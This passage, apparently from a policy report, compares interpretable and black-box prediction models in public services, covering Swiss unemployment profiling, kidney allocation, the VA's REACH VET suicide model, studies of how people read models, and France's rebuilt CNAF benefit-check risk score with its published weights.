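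Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) do less well against carefully tuned models. TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets that opened in 2025, initially ranked EBMs above linear models but below the leading boosted trees and neural networks. A ranking doesn't show whether the difference in performance is large enough to matter. The benchmark also includes tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables that can be applied to a new one with little or no further training. These did especially well on small datasets. Most studies of readable models still use XGBoost as the black-box comparison, so they may understate how much predictive performance an agency would now give up by choosing a readable model.

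Two American studies of soldiers and veterans show how little the form of the model can matter when everything else stays the same. *Does Machine Learning Improve Prediction of VA Primary Care Reliance* compared six kinds of model, including logistic regression, at predicting which Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) patients would get most of their primary care from the VA in the following year. All six used the same 61 patient characteristics. Their AUCs ranged from 0.873 to 0.892, with boosted trees highest. Given 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one who mostly relied on the VA and one who didn't, the best model would rank about 19 more pairs correctly than the worst.

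*Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers after leaving active service* (2024) deals with a much rarer outcome. Of 800,579 soldiers, 2,084 died by suicide after leaving the army. A LASSO regression distinguished them from the other soldiers as well as ensembles of several machine-learning methods did, except over the shortest periods.

### Swiss jobseekers

The study by Räz, which smoothed the spikes in an EBM's income curve, gives the fullest account of how much predictive performance is lost at each step towards readability. It uses the records of everyone who received Swiss unemployment benefits from 2014 to 2019, between 164,000 and 181,000 people a year. The models predicted which jobseekers would draw benefits in every one of the first 12 months, as about a fifth did. They had 57 inputs, including age, language skills, former income and the industry of the last job.

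Räz trained each model on one year's data and tested it on the next year's, as an employment office would have to. He ran the last test, on 2019 data, only after finishing all the other work. The two right-hand columns show how many more pairs per 1,000 each model orders wrongly than XGBoost does.

| Year predicted | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | Extra wrong pairs, regression | Extra wrong pairs, EBM |
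|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.7523 | 0.7681 | 0.7750 | 23 | 7 |
| 2016 | 0.7496 | 0.7674 | 0.7739 | 24 | 7 |
| 2017 | 0.7482 | 0.7630 | 0.7706 | 22 | 8 |
| 2018 | 0.7443 | 0.7607 | 0.7697 | 25 | 9 |
| 2019 | 0.7589 | 0.7593 | 0.7619 | 3 | 3 |

Until 2018, replacing straight lines with curves and adding terms for pairs of inputs closed about two thirds of the performance gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. This fits Rudin's point that linear models are often too simple. Every year, the EBM also outperformed a random forest, the type of model that several employment services in other countries use.

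Räz nonetheless concludes that Rudin is not quite right to call the trade-off a myth, because XGBoost performed best every time. The two disagree less about the numbers than about the tolerance θ. With a tolerance of 0.01 in AUC, an office would count the EBM among the near-best models in every year, but with a tolerance of 0.005 it would do so only in 2019.

Part of the gap exists because Räz limited the EBM to 30 pair terms to keep it readable, despite finding that more of them made it more accurate. A reader still has to go through 57 curves and 30 heat maps.

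Räz shrank the EBM by backward selection, dropping the five least important inputs at a time. Removing up to a third of the inputs lowered the AUC only slightly. With the five most important inputs and a few pair terms, the AUC for 2015 was just under 0.74, which means about 30 more misranked pairs per 1,000 than with the full EBM. That loss is about four times as large as the loss from choosing an EBM over XGBoost. Versions with 30 and 15 inputs scored between the five-input version and the full EBM, and the one with 15 still beat the full logistic regression in every year up to 2018.

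Smoothing the jagged curves of the 30-input version reduced predictive performance a little more, most noticeably in 2016. Räz used the same amount of smoothing in each year, and a developer who adjusted it for each curve could probably lose less. The small gap in the table is therefore for the largest and roughest version, and a model that a caseworker could explain in person would have a larger gap.

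All of these AUCs may be too high, though not necessarily by the same amount. Räz could not establish when officials had recorded some of the inputs, so a few may contain information from after the prediction date.

### Where the cost arose in kidney allocation

A readable model can do as well as a black box in most cases and much worse in a few, and an average gap can hide this. An October 2026 study of donated kidneys shows the problem. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate while one transplant centre after another turns them down. The organisation handling a kidney can offer it out of sequence to place it faster, but that bypasses patients higher on the waiting list.

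In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100,674 kidneys to estimate the probability p that someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence at 1, and the penalty for needlessly moving an easy-to-place one out of sequence at 0.5. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for staying in sequence and 0.5p for leaving it. The two are equal at p = 2/3, so a kidney should leave the sequence if p is below 2/3.

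The readable part of the system is a decision tree and 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for p, based on separate kidneys that match it. One rule covers kidneys with a poor overall quality score, scarring and damaged blood vessels. Its interval runs from 3% to 7%, far below two thirds, so it recommends leaving the sequence. Another rule's interval runs from 49% to 71%, which includes two thirds, so it makes no recommendation.

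If the tree and the rules recommend the same thing, or only one of them makes a recommendation, the system follows it. Otherwise it defers the case, and in the study XGBoost then decided. On 21,574 test kidneys, the average cost of a decision looked like this:

| Kidneys | Share of test set | XGBoost alone | Readable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rules agree | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Only the tree makes a recommendation | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
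| Only the rules make a recommendation | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| All | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 |

Readable rules were enough to decide 93.5% of the cases, and the average cost was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the two readable models made a recommendation. These kidneys were mostly of middling quality and were also difficult for XGBoost. An organisation could cut most of the extra cost by sending these cases to its staff too, if the staff decide them at least as well as XGBoost would.

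The deferred kidneys add nothing to the gap because XGBoost handled them in both columns. A system with no black box would have to leave these kidneys to people, and the study did not test how well people would do.

The test set included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that no patient had received. The readable system would have marked 1,920 of them for faster placement, and XGBoost would have marked 2,079, or 159 more. Some of those 159 might have gone to patients, though marking a kidney does not guarantee that anyone accepts it.

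In the study, a rule based only on the standard quality score was right about 73.9% of the time. The readable system reached 80.2%, and XGBoost, a black-box model, reached 81.5%. An organisation that still relied on the score would therefore get more than four fifths of XGBoost's improvement by switching to the readable rules.

### A redesign towards complexity

The VA rebuilt one of its own models, REACH VET, in the opposite direction. Each month, REACH VET scans patients' health records and picks out the 0.1% at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. Staff then review these patients' care and contact them. The model flagged about 6,800 patients a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

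The first version, a proof of concept, was a logistic regression with 381 variables. According to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, the VA used cross-validation to decide how many to keep and selected 61 with an elastic net, which combines the LASSO's penalty with one on squared weights. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients*, found that the smaller model identified about the same share of suicides as the larger one. They also tried several machine-learning methods, with similar results. The best of these, a sum of many small decision trees, placed 10.7% of suicides among the 1% of veterans with the highest predicted risk. The VA chose the regression and introduced it nationally in 2017.

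Kessler told Government Executive that as a developer adds variables, a model's accuracy rises, then flattens, and eventually falls (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025).

In June 2025 the VA replaced this model with REACH VET 2.0, an ensemble that combines several models and has 650 inputs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new version identifies more cases and concentrates more of the risk among the patients it ranks highest. The summary gives no figure for either improvement. Even an exact figure would not show what the extra complexity contributed, because the VA changed much else at the same time:

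| | Earlier model | REACH VET 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Penalised regression | Ensemble |
| Inputs | 61 | 650, including facts about the patient's area |
| Patient records | 2009–2011 | 2016–2019, more than 7 million veterans |
| Sexual trauma in the military, partner violence | Left out | Included |
| Race and ethnicity | Included | Removed |

*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) traces the last two changes to a 2024 news investigation, which reported that the old model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also left out sexual trauma, which one in three women veterans report to their VA doctors. A regression could have included those inputs just as well, and newer records would probably have improved it too.

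To isolate the effect of complexity, the VA would have to train a penalised regression on the same 650 inputs and patients and compare it with the new ensemble. Kessler and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2017 and found little difference, but they had older data and fewer inputs. The new ensemble may well be better than any regression, but the published summary cannot show that, and the VA now has a model whose weights are much harder for outsiders to inspect.

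The earlier model left room for improvement. Kessler told Government Executive that the 0.1% of patients it flagged accounted for 2% to 3% of all suicides in the VA. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that very few flagged patients died by suicide and that most suicides occurred in the lower-risk group. Any list limited to one patient in a thousand is likely to miss most suicides.

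Changing which patients the model ranks might help more than changing its form. Kessler also said that applying a different model only to recently hospitalised veterans would find three times as many of those who later die by suicide, for the same money and effort. Better predictions save lives only if staff respond effectively. McCarthy reports that REACH VET led to more completed appointments and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but found no significant link with deaths.

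### Costs and gains that a test score misses

Training a readable model takes little computing time. On an ordinary desktop computer, Räz's EBMs took about 20 minutes to train on four years of data, compared with a few minutes for XGBoost. Expert time is scarcer than computing time. The German intensive-care team needed four hours to review its graphs, and a hospital that retrains its model every year has to set aside that time again.

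Time spent making a model readable can also improve its accuracy. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team fix the data and redefine the problem. Rudin credits interpretability with making the predictions more accurate overall. Comparing models on the same finished dataset cannot measure this benefit.

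Conditions also change after a model goes into use. In the Swiss study, the AUC of a second type of boosted trees fell from 0.767 for 2018 to 0.750 for 2019, while that of logistic regression rose from 0.744 to 0.759. Räz suspects that the boosted trees had fitted the earlier years too closely, but he cannot explain why logistic regression improved. The results show that a lead of 0.02 may disappear within a year. One year is not enough to show that simple models hold up longer, especially since XGBoost stayed ahead.

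A model can also score well on tests by repeating past decisions, including bad ones. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare their 113 readable rules with medical research. For eight rules, the agent proposed the opposite action. Six of these concern acute kidney injury. Transplant centres have been reluctant to accept kidneys with this condition, although recent studies suggest that many of them work well. A model that predicts those refusals is scored as accurate even if the refusals were mistakes. Doctors would need to check the agent's proposals, because it chose both the literature and the criteria. This is feasible for 113 rules but not for 21,574 separate predictions.

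A more accurate score does not necessarily help the people it ranks. Räz describes two Swiss trials of tools for profiling jobseekers. A trial in 21 employment offices found no significant effect on whether people later had jobs. In the other trial, in the canton of Fribourg, jobseekers returned to work sooner even though the tool predicted rather poorly and caseworkers disliked it.

### When simplicity costs fairness

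The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan raised a different objection in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019). They proved that when a simple model gives the same score to people whose real chances differ, there is a more complex model that is both more accurate and fairer to a disadvantaged group. They also proved that simplifying a model creates a reason to use group membership against that group, even if there was none before.

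In an invented example, a city has 100 places on a training course and 200 applicants, all with diplomas. Half the applicants are from an advantaged group and half are from a disadvantaged one. In both groups, 80% of applicants who have worked recently would finish the course, compared with 40% of the rest. In the advantaged group, 75 applicants have worked recently, compared with 25 in the disadvantaged group.

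A simple model that asks only about the diploma gives everyone a 60% chance of finishing, so the city has to draw lots. It could instead use one of two more complex rules:

| Rule | Places for the disadvantaged group | Expected to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among all 200 | 50 | 60 |
| First admit the 25 disadvantaged applicants with recent work, then draw lots | 57 | 63 |
| Admit everyone with recent work | 25 | 80 |

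The second rule beats the lottery on both counts, as the proof implies. The simple model also creates the incentive to use group membership that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe. An official who knows only that all 200 applicants have a diploma could predict better by considering each applicant's group, since 70% of advantaged applicants would finish and only 50% of the others. Once the model includes recent work, group membership no longer improves its predictions.

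The proof is weaker support for black boxes than it may seem. It shows that a better complex rule exists, but not that a developer who trains for accuracy will find it. The most accurate rule in the table halves the disadvantaged group's places, and the rule that improves on both counts treats applicants differently by group, which the law may forbid. A model with two inputs is also still readable, so the example is a reason to include recent work, but not a reason to hide how the model uses it. The objection is strongest against very short scorecards and trees, which give many different people the same prediction.

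A developer can also make a readable model fairer by changing its thresholds. Räz first set one threshold for everybody, so that an EBM would find 80% of the people heading for long-term unemployment, and saw that false positives became more common with age. Giving each of three age groups its own threshold made the false-positive rates much more equal without changing the model's curves. Total accuracy rose, but the model found only 66% of those people, partly because Räz chose the new thresholds to balance false positives and false negatives, which made them stricter overall.

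## Whether people notice errors in a model they can read

A readable model can be slightly less accurate than a black box, as it was with the Swiss jobseekers. An organisation benefits from the readability only if somebody reads the model and acts on what they find. Several research teams have tested whether people do this, and the results depend on what the reader is trying to do.

### Three tasks for a reader

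The housing agency's first formula adds 0.8 to the log-odds for each late income declaration. A caseworker who knows this can *predict the model's output*. For example, the caseworker expects a claimant with three late declarations to have a high score before looking it up.

The caseworker may also need to *distrust a single result*. If the claimant declared late three times because of a long hospital stay, the formula has worked as designed, but its score is a poor guide to this case. An auditor instead needs to *find a fault in the model as a whole*, such as a weight with the wrong sign, which affects every file but can't be detected from any single file.

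Someone can be good at predicting a model's output, knowing when to distrust a result, or finding a fault in the whole model, and bad at the other two. To predict the output, a reader needs only the formula. To distrust a result, the reader has to notice something about the case that the formula ignores. To find a fault in the whole model, the reader needs knowledge of the subject and enough time to go through every input.

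### Pricing flats with the formula in view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the first two tasks in four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online work. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Some saw the formula with its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, but everyone saw all eight facts about each flat. The researchers chose flats for which, with one exception, both versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model rather than from what it predicted.

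The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The participants practised on ten flats and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve new flats, those with a model then guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. On ordinary flats, people with a model made better estimates than those without one, but they would have done even better by always copying the model's prediction.

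The researchers used the last two flats to test whether people would notice a large mistake. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input formula prices it about $640,000 above a slightly larger one-bedroom flat with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not. The other was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who saw the formula also made worse estimates of its sale price. On both flats, participants with no model did better than those with one.

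The later experiments varied the procedure:

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | (original version) | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Divided all prices by ten, to match typical American ones | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before introducing the model | No clear difference |
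| 4 | 800 | Warned half the participants about unusual flats | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The researchers proposed two causes. One is information overload: people busy with a display of weights may overlook a strange combination of rooms. The other is anchoring, in which people stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula could work out its inflated prediction, so they had a high number in mind when they made their own estimate. People with the black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and they guessed its prediction too low.

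The fourth experiment removed that source of anchoring by leaving out the guessing step, but people who saw the formula still did worse. Half the participants saw a red message above each unusual flat that pointed out its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider it. These participants moved further from the model's prediction, and among them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

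This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. People might also defer more to a model they understand, and a message telling them to allow for the odd layout would counteract that too. Writing such a message also requires knowing which cases are unusual. The researchers knew because they had picked the flats. An agency would need software that compares each new file with past ones, as the paper suggests.

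The participants were not professionals, they earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, and they lost nothing by making a bad estimate. The experiments used only one kind of model and a few unusual flats. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's output and made the least accurate estimates, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The finding still matters for longer models, because a caseworker with an EBM's 57 curves would have far more to take in.

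The researchers could see at once from the formula that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual flats to exploit this fault. They note that a black box would have been harder to debug. Seeing the weights therefore seems to have helped the researchers find a fault in the model as a whole, but distracted people who were pricing one flat at a time.

### Other tests of transparent assistance

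People may do better with a transparent model when they know the field. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested software that helps sleep specialists mark arousals, which are brief awakenings, in a night's recordings. The specialists' scores, which fell for both missed and false arousals, averaged 18% higher with transparent assistance than with black-box assistance, and about 30% higher when they used the software for quality control. Their total counts of arousals were not significantly more accurate, although the study was small.

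Quality control means checking a judgement already made. In the third apartment experiment, people also formed their own view first, and seeing the formula did them no harm. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that this order explains the results, but an agency could easily try the same order.

In another experiment, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model worked had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for people who could not. This difference of about 6% was not statistically significant.

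Noticing an error can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied people who classified cases with help from a concept bottleneck model. When some of the predicted concepts were wrong, people tended to reject the model's final answer even if it was correct. Wrong concepts had almost no effect on the accuracy of people who could correct them. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and no case had more than two wrong concepts. Still, the results suggest that organisations should let staff correct wrong concepts, not just accept or reject the answer.

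### Experts who read the whole model

Experts have found real faults when they had time to go through every curve, as two senior physicians and a developer at a German hospital did in the review of 85 graphs described earlier. Their best-supported finding was that the procedure for the blood-clotting test had changed, because the hospital could confirm this without relying on anyone's opinion of the curve.

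Hegselmann and colleagues had to shrink the model before physicians could review it. They started with 1,423 features, which would have taken about 67 hours to review at the team's pace of under three minutes per graph, so they limited the model to 80 single-input curves and up to 20 pair terms. With 80 features, the AUC rose from 0.652 to 0.681, but the score on the measure better suited to rare outcomes fell from 0.151 to 0.130. Both changes are within the study's margin of error.

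The team also agreed in advance on what would count as a problem. For each graph, they first decided what it showed, then whether any of the listed problems applied, and then whether the problem was serious enough to remove the graph. This order makes it harder to dismiss a graph just because it looks odd. The study can't show that every removal was right, because the physicians judged plausibility and nobody tested the removed graphs against an independent source.

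Some faults are obvious to anyone who knows the subject. When Wang and colleagues opened the sepsis model in GAM Changer, the scale for children's body temperature started at 10°F. No living child is that cold, so the low readings had to be errors in the data.

It is often harder to work out why a curve has a strange shape than to notice it. Chang and colleagues traced the dip at 332 on the measure of lung function to missing values that somebody had filled in with the average. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) examined a dip at nearly the same point by sampling 10,000 additive models that performed almost equally well. In 7,012 of them the curve jumped down there, but in some of the others it jumped up. The paper suggests that the cause may be a lack of data, because only about one patient in 8,000 fell in that range. These explanations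 are hard to reconcile, since filling in an average should put many patients at the same value. A reader would have to go back to the patient records to settle what caused the dip.

A curve can also have many steps that hardly matter. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tested whether a language model could find planted flaws in clinical models using only queries. The language model reported an average of 1.5 problems per run for logistic regressions, 4.1 for neural networks, 19.0 for boosted trees and 22.5 for EBMs. Of these problems, 81% were steps, which boosted trees and EBMs have by design. It reported more problems per run for models without a planted flaw (17.3) than for models with one (10.0).

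Many of these reports correctly described something the model did, but failed the study's check of its average behaviour. Only 12% of them applied to at least 5% of the patients. People who read an EBM's curves directly could easily be misled in the same way, so each graph should show how many patients a step affects.

### Reading a model or reading an explanation of it

An auditor of a black box has to estimate how much each input matters, using methods such as SHAP and LIME. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested both methods on a readable heart disease model, whose true ranking of inputs could be calculated exactly. With 500 samples, SHAP put about 94% of pairs of inputs in the right order. LIME ordered about 81% correctly, however many samples it used. Only about six of the ten inputs LIME ranked highest were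 in the true top ten, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed about four of the inputs most worth checking.

This comparison involved no human readers. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes further results of a study, apparently the one by Bell and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which extra information about a model did not necessarily help people understand it. SHAP explanations of single predictions were most useful when they differed clearly from the model's general pattern, and their usefulness depended heavily on the task.

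### Child-welfare workers with a score on the screen

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied what staff do during a working day, which experiments with paid volunteers can't show. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, they analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20.

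The score came from a LASSO regression with 460 inputs, much like the model in the Sibyl study, but these teams did not see Sibyl's bars. Their screen showed only the score and the predicted share of children with each score who would be removed from home within two years. That share was below 5% for scores under 9 and reached 35% at a score of 20.

The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and looked at the score after their first discussion. If the score matched their view, they moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. An error in the model would therefore pass unnoticed whenever the resulting score matched what the team already thought.

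Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". They could have agreed to investigate above a certain removal rate, but nobody discussed the rates.

When a score contradicted them, they usually argued that the model was wrong because it relied too heavily on a family's history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or lacked information about the family's present situation. The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions, and identified only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. One was a score of 16 for possible physical abuse, and the other was a 20 for alleged sexual abuse.

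Some of the caseworkers' objections were correct. The model did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect an injury described there. Other objections were based on wrong guesses about the inputs. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a drunk-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. After three hours of training, some staff still did not know which records the model used. A plain list of inputs would have corrected that mistake. The study does not show which decisions were right, so we can't tell how often the teams were wrong to overrule the score.

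Staff did act on high scores in a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026). Supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual case records arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The benefit seems to have come from the score itself, so a model may help children even if staff cannot read it, though staff would then need some other protection against its errors.

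### Lawyers and judges who did not use the tool

Sometimes people never read the model. For *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing. Interviews pointed to established work habits, doubts about the benefits and ethical concerns about the design. Some lawyers also distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, an objection the caseworkers in Colorado also raised.

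A project summary by Zhao, a student on Abrams's research team, appears to describe the same software. Public defenders in Las Vegas accessed it through a website, and it based its predictions on the offence, criminal history, age and judge. It is unclear from the article's abstract and the summary whether the website showed these inputs or their effects. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether lawyers adopt prediction tools, but not about whether seeing the inputs would help them find errors.

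Judges in Pennsylvania also overwhelmingly ignored a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials. The study attributes this mainly to how the courts are organised, including local customs about the reports judges receive before sentencing, rather than to distrust of algorithms. Showing the judges more of the formula would not have changed those customs.

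### Who can make use of a readable model

Readable models help builders and auditors most, because one fault they find can affect thousands of decisions. The German team's four hours of work applied to every patient the model would later score. A screener in Douglas County who spent two seconds on each of the 460 inputs would need about 15 minutes per report, which is longer than the average discussion of one. Auditors also need the training data, because without it they may be unable to tell whether a strange curve matters. In the Netherlands, an inspectorate with access to a public risk model found errors in its formula.

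Front-line staff probably need something much shorter than the full model. A list of what the model leaves out would help them judge when they have relevant information that it doesn't use, and a warning could point them to unusual cases. The evidence for the warning comes from people pricing flats, so an agency should test it with its own staff first. Staff may also be less likely to follow a bad prediction if they are asked to form their own view before they see the score. But the Colorado teams did this and hardly ever changed their minds after seeing it, so an agency should measure whether staff still respond to scores that are right.

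A claimant also has only one case, but knows whether the recorded facts are true and has a strong reason to check them carefully. None of these studies tested readers whose own income or freedom depended on the score.

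## How France rebuilt the score that selects benefit files for checks

The 101 local offices of France's Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) pay family, housing, disability and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households. CNAF uses a risk score to estimate which households have been overpaid, so that inspectors can check those files first. Groups that represent claimants spent years trying to obtain the score's formula. In January 2026, CNAF replaced the version it had built in 2018 and published the inputs, weights and code of the new one.

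CNAF describes the new model in a technical note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). In 2024 the old score led to 166,000 of the agency's 31.5 million checks, or about 0.5%, but most of the others were automatic comparisons with data from other agencies. The score matters much more for in-person checks, where an inspector visits claimants at home or meets them at a local office. CNAF attributes 46% of these to the score, although its other figures imply about 60%. According to CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), corrections in 2025 averaged €5,730 for an in-person check and €470 for a check of documents.

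### A readable formula that outsiders could not read

The old score was already a logistic regression. CNAF's head of statistics says in the launch press pack, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), that the new model keeps this form. The redesign changed the inputs and ended the secrecy, but it did not replace a complex model with a simple one. The old score ran from 0 to 1, and a score closer to 1 meant a higher probability of overpayment, according to Amnesty International (2024), which is challenging the old score in court.

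Outsiders know about the old inputs mostly from earlier versions of the score. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code that CNAF used from 2010 to 2018, after first receiving a copy with almost every input name hidden. Its *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* counts some forty inputs, including place of residence, how often a claimant logged in to the website, how many emails they exchanged with the agency, and the time since their last check. Working while receiving a disability allowance was one of the inputs that raised the score most. One local director had defended the score by arguing that "no one can explain why a file is targeted", though anyone with the weights could have explained it.

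CNAF refused to release the 2018 version. La Quadrature du Net asked for it again on 28 January 2026 and two days later still had neither its inputs nor its weights, according to the group's court filing, *Mémoire en observations*. We therefore don't know how many inputs that version had. The nearest comparison for the new model's 17 inputs is the forty or so in the earlier versions.

### Random checks, a narrow target and fixed weights

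CNAF trained the new model on 12,000 files from its 2022 and 2023 surveys of payment errors, for which it checks 6,000 randomly chosen households a year. Random selection matters because inspectors find errors only in the files they check, so a model trained on files that the old score selected would have partly reproduced that score's choices.

The label marks files with an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months. These made up 18% of the files. The minimum duration excludes errors that would probably disappear without a check. CNAF left out underpayments because only 10% of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments. Inspectors still correct both when they open a file, and a quarter of the money in all of CNAF's corrections goes to claimants. The label does not measure fraud, which requires intent. Only 7% of the checks that the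 score led to in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

Some of the effects CNAF estimated from the 12,000 files rest on very few cases. Legal guardians manage about 360 of the files (3%), and about 22 of those (6%) had a large overpayment. CNAF's note gives no margins of error for these effects.

CNAF chose logistic regression because people can understand it and it needs little computing power. It will keep the weights fixed for several years to avoid a feedback loop, in which groups with high scores get more checks, inspectors find more errors among them, and a retrained model then raises their scores further. But fixed weights go out of date. The 2018 version used data from October 2015 to March 2017 and stayed in use until January 2026, even though France reformed its in-work benefit in 2019 and its housing benefit in 2021. CNAF could avoid both problems by retraining only on each new year's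 random checks.

### Which sensitive inputs CNAF kept

CNAF's rule is to keep a sensitive input only if benefit law can explain its link with overpayments. It applied the rule before any statistical selection:

| Candidate input | Decision | CNAF's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Left out | No benefit rule depends on it |
| Address | Left out | No benefit rule explains why it should affect errors |
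| Nationality | Left out | Benefit rules do differ by nationality, but the input is too sensitive |
| Children's ages | Kept | Entitlement ends at certain ages |
| Disability benefits | Allowed, then dropped | The law could explain a link, but the input did not pass the statistical selection |
| Income and benefits received | Kept | Many benefits depend on income |
| Logins, phone calls, documents exchanged | Left out | Ethical grounds |
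| Past checks and disputes | Left out | Ethical grounds |

A claimant or a court can look up the regulation that CNAF relies on. But even if the regulation explains why families with adult children make more errors, that doesn't show that it is right to check them more often.

### The published effects

The new score combines two models, one for the months before March 2025 and one for the months since. That month, CNAF began using data from employers and other agencies to fill in the quarterly income declarations for its two main low-income benefits, the in-work benefit and the minimum income benefit (RSA). Declarations since then contain fewer errors. Checks normally go back two years, so CNAF needs both models until March 2027.

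CNAF publishes each effect as an odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds of a large overpayment relative to a reference category. The odds ratio equals e raised to the input's weight, as does the multiplier of 2.2 for each late declaration in the housing agency's formula. Categories missing from the table have an odds ratio of 1, and a dash means the model does not use the input.

| Input | First model | Second model |
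|---|---|---|
| Work situation of the adults | Partner not working 1.3; both working 0.8; one retired 0.8 | 1.3; 0.8; 0.6 |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Children's activity | Student 1.5; no activity 1.6; other 1.2 | – |
| Legal guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All benefits, per month | €200–1,400: 1.5; more: 1.9 | 1.8; 2.9 |
| Family allowance, per month | €155–335: 0.9; more: 0.8 | – |
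| Supplement for large families, per month | Under €191: 1.9; €191–195: 1.4; more: 1.6 | – |
| In-work benefit, per month | Under €150: 1.2; €150–250: 1.9; more: 2.7 | 1.5; 2.0; 2.6 |
| RSA, per month | Under €545: 1.3; €545–560: 1.2; more: 1.8 | – |
| Income, as a multiple of the minimum wage | 0.4–0.6: 0.8; 0.6–1.5: 1.1; 2 or more: 0.5 | 0.4–0.6: 0.8; 1.5–2: 0.8; 2 or more: 0.4 |
| Some income disregarded in the past 12 months | 1.2 | – |
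| Child maintenance in quarterly declarations | Received 1.9; not received 1.9 | – |
| Change in self-employment in the past 24 months | 1.8 | – |
| Student confirmed keeping their housing over the summer | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Support plan for an RSA recipient | 0.9 | – |
| Monthly childcare form | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Stops and starts in RSA over 24 months | One 1.1; two or more 1.3 | 1.5; 1.8 |
| Any self-employment in the past 24 months | – | 1.8 |
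| Repeated downward corrections of pre-filled income | – | 2.9 |

Because CNAF divided the amounts into ranges, this regression can be read much like an additive model with stepped curves. The effect of income, for example, is not linear. In the sampled files, 15% of households with no income had large overpayments, compared with 26% of those with some income but less than 0.4 times the minimum wage and 4% of those earning at least twice the minimum wage.

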